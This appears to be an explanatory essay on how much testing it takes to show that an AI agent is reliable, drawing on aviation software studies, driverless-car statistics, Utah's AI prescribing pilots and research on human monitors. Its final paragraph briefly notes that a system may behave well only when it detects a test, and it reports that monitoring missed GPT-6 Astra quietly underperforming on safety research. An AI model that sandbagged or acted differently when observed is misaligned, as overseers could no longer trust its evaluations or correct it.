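Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average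 of 114 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same standard takes only 16 days of testing. Office agents are closer to this exception than flight controls, because a company can run thousands of stored requests in parallel overnight. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than running the test.

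Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a period *t*₀ without failure, their formula puts the chance that it will run for a further period *t* without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 30,000 refunds without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another 10,000 without one at 75%, and the chance of another 30,000 at only 50%.

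Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns as well. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely do. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. This supports the pessimists about patching, though a new model that removes many kinds of failure at once need not show the same diminishing returns.

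Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's fleet had not quite driven that far by June 2026, so its record on injuries is much more informative than its record on deaths.

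None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They also noted that fast computers had made very large simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If a marking program misses a fifth of errors at random, 30,000 clean trials still support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 8,000, but if it is wrong about the task in the same way as the agent, no number of trials will expose the error.

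### Why can a clean record mislead?

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system, that future requests resemble past ones and that failures are independent. Language-model products often violate all three.

A clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. If a provider replaces the model every month and the refund desk restarts its count each time, 1,000 requests a day will never support a claim of reliability above about 99.99%. A history of successful updates helps only a little. By another formula in their 1993 paper, someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in a row should put the chance of the next success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 10/11, or 91%, after nine good updates. An airline can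 reduce the problem by keeping the old model until the new one has passed a test on stored requests.

Reliability also depends on who uses the system and for what. In October 2025 Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic try out an AI system that renews prescriptions. By the company's figures, its system had agreed with physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases before the launch. Four disagreements in 500 cases would put the true rate of disagreement below about 1.8%. But ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in the first months of use, physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals the system recommended, or 3% after a second physician had reviewed them. The urgent-care figure was a poor guide to the disagreement rate for renewals because treating an urgent-care patient is a different task from renewing a prescription.

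Correlated failures make a test look larger than it is. If an agent runs through 300 stored requests a hundred times each, it produces 30,000 results. But if it always passes or always fails a given request, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and a perfect score supports a claim of 99% reliability, not 99.99%. The same problem arises when a storm cancels forty flights and thousands of passengers send nearly identical requests on one day.

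### What will Utah's acne pilot show?

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne. A patient answers questions and scans her face with a phone, and the system assesses the acne and chooses a treatment. The pilot has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column of the table applies the rule of three.

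| Patients | What physicians do | If they find no serious error, the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | Depends on the number of patients |

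To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement with physicians. The last requirement is loose, because even if physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%. Most disagreements would presumably be minor, such as a preference for a different cream. In the renewal pilot, the company rated the reported disagreements as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But even after 500 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 170 patients.

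The case for the pilot rests partly on those 500 patients and partly on limits to the harm the system could do. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin. Fixed rules stop it from treating anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Doctors know from long experience how much harm these medicines can do, and that knowledge applies whoever writes the prescription. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every case.

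The third stage would be slow to expose a rare error that patients don't notice. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one each month contains such an error. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks of the 12-month pilot, which leaves about nine months. Over that time, the 10% sample has only about a 60% chance of including any of the nine errors.

Utah has set a stricter test for Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions in a state pilot. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The office also changed the test for Doctronic, which once needed 250 prescriptions in total to advance and now needs 250 in each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been split equally among ten groups, a perfect record on the 25 in each group would have shown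 only that the group's error rate was below about 11%.

The evidence still comes largely from the companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum, a medical journal, which found limited evidence from before the Doctronic launch and called for independent evaluation. Utah says that outside auditors now review the pilots' records and test their safeguards. Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. This gives Nolla a reason to consider harm to patients when it decides how much checking is worthwhile.

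### Can a person watch for rare failures?

Many companies plan to keep a person watching the system in case it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this works badly. Designers automate a job because people are unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the machine, which people do poorly. Research on attention had found that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. The person's skills also fade from lack of practice, yet they have to take over in the situations the machine can't handle.

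Better agents make the reviewer's job harder. A clerk who reviews 200 refunds a day from an agent that is right 99.9% of the time will see about one real mistake a week. If she also wrongly objects to 1% of correct refunds, she will raise about ten false alarms for every real mistake. False alarms were common even among experts in Utah's renewal pilot. When a second physician's review raised agreement with the AI from 91% to 97%, about two thirds of the first physicians' objections apparently disappeared.

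In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then at Harvard, had 181 recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI recommendations. Recruiters given the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and assessed them less accurately than those given the weaker one. Hiring is a matter of judgment and the experiment didn't involve rare failures, but it suggests that a company can't assume a checker who catches 70% of errors now will still catch 70% next year.

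The airline can measure what share of mistakes a clerk catches by planting known ones among the refunds she checks. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If the clerk finds 14 of 20 planted mistakes, she catches about 70%, and the airline can use that figure in the break-even calculation. Planted mistakes also give her something to find. But they work only for kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of, so the airline still has to investigate complaints and check refused refunds.

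### How reliable are the people who do these jobs now?

Few employers require a new clerk to process 3,000 refunds without an error before letting her work unsupervised. In most jobs, she only has to make about as few mistakes as her colleagues, and people make quite a lot. In a 2003 observational study of 50 American pharmacies, Elizabeth Flynn, Kenneth Barker and Brian Carnahan found 77 errors in 4,481 filled prescriptions, or 1.7%, and judged five of them clinically important. The pharmacies were therefore not quite 99% reliable (two nines) if every error counts, and almost 99.9% reliable (three nines) if only the important ones do.

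Filling a prescription is a different task from choosing one, so this is only a rough standard for Nolla's system, but it shows how much evidence is needed to compare a system with people. It would take about 180 cases without an error to show that a system makes fewer errors of any kind than those pharmacies did, and about 2,700 to show that it makes fewer important errors. The larger number is more than five times the number of patients whose cases physicians will review in full.

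Littlewood and Strigini accept that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk where the people it replaces often fail, and give robotic surgery as an example. A company should still compare how much damage failures do, as well as how often they happen. A tired pharmacist makes mistakes at one counter until her shift ends, while an agent that misreads a fare rule may repeat the mistake at every airport until somebody notices. An agent with the same average failure rate as a person can therefore be more dangerous, unless the company limits how much the agent can do before someone checks a sample of its work.

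### Would general intelligence change the calculation?

The rule of three doesn't depend on how a system works. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ whether or not the system is generally intelligent. General intelligence might lower *f*, but the airline would need just as many clean trials to find out whether it had.

Employers trust people on much less evidence because they already know a great deal about people in general. A medical exam can test a few hundred facts and still predict how a doctor will practise, because generations of doctors have taken such exams and then treated patients. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this kind of prior knowledge only where the new system closely resembles ones with a known record, and they found no way to measure such resemblance for software.

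*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that some experts want AI systems that prescribe to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Slides from the State of Utah include the idea of licensing AI much as the state licenses physicians, with a "digital residency" under state monitoring. A residency would provide better evidence of safety than an exam, because an AI system can pass an exam that few doctors pass and then make a mistake that no doctor would. General intelligence would not solve this problem, because a system could match people's range of abilities and still make quite different mistakes.

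In some ways, a generally intelligent system would be harder to test. A system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on some safety research. A wider range of abilities also means more jobs to test. An airline that has seen 3,000 refunds handled without an error has evidence of 99.9% reliability on refunds, but it would need another 3,000 error-free trials to make the same claim about bookings.
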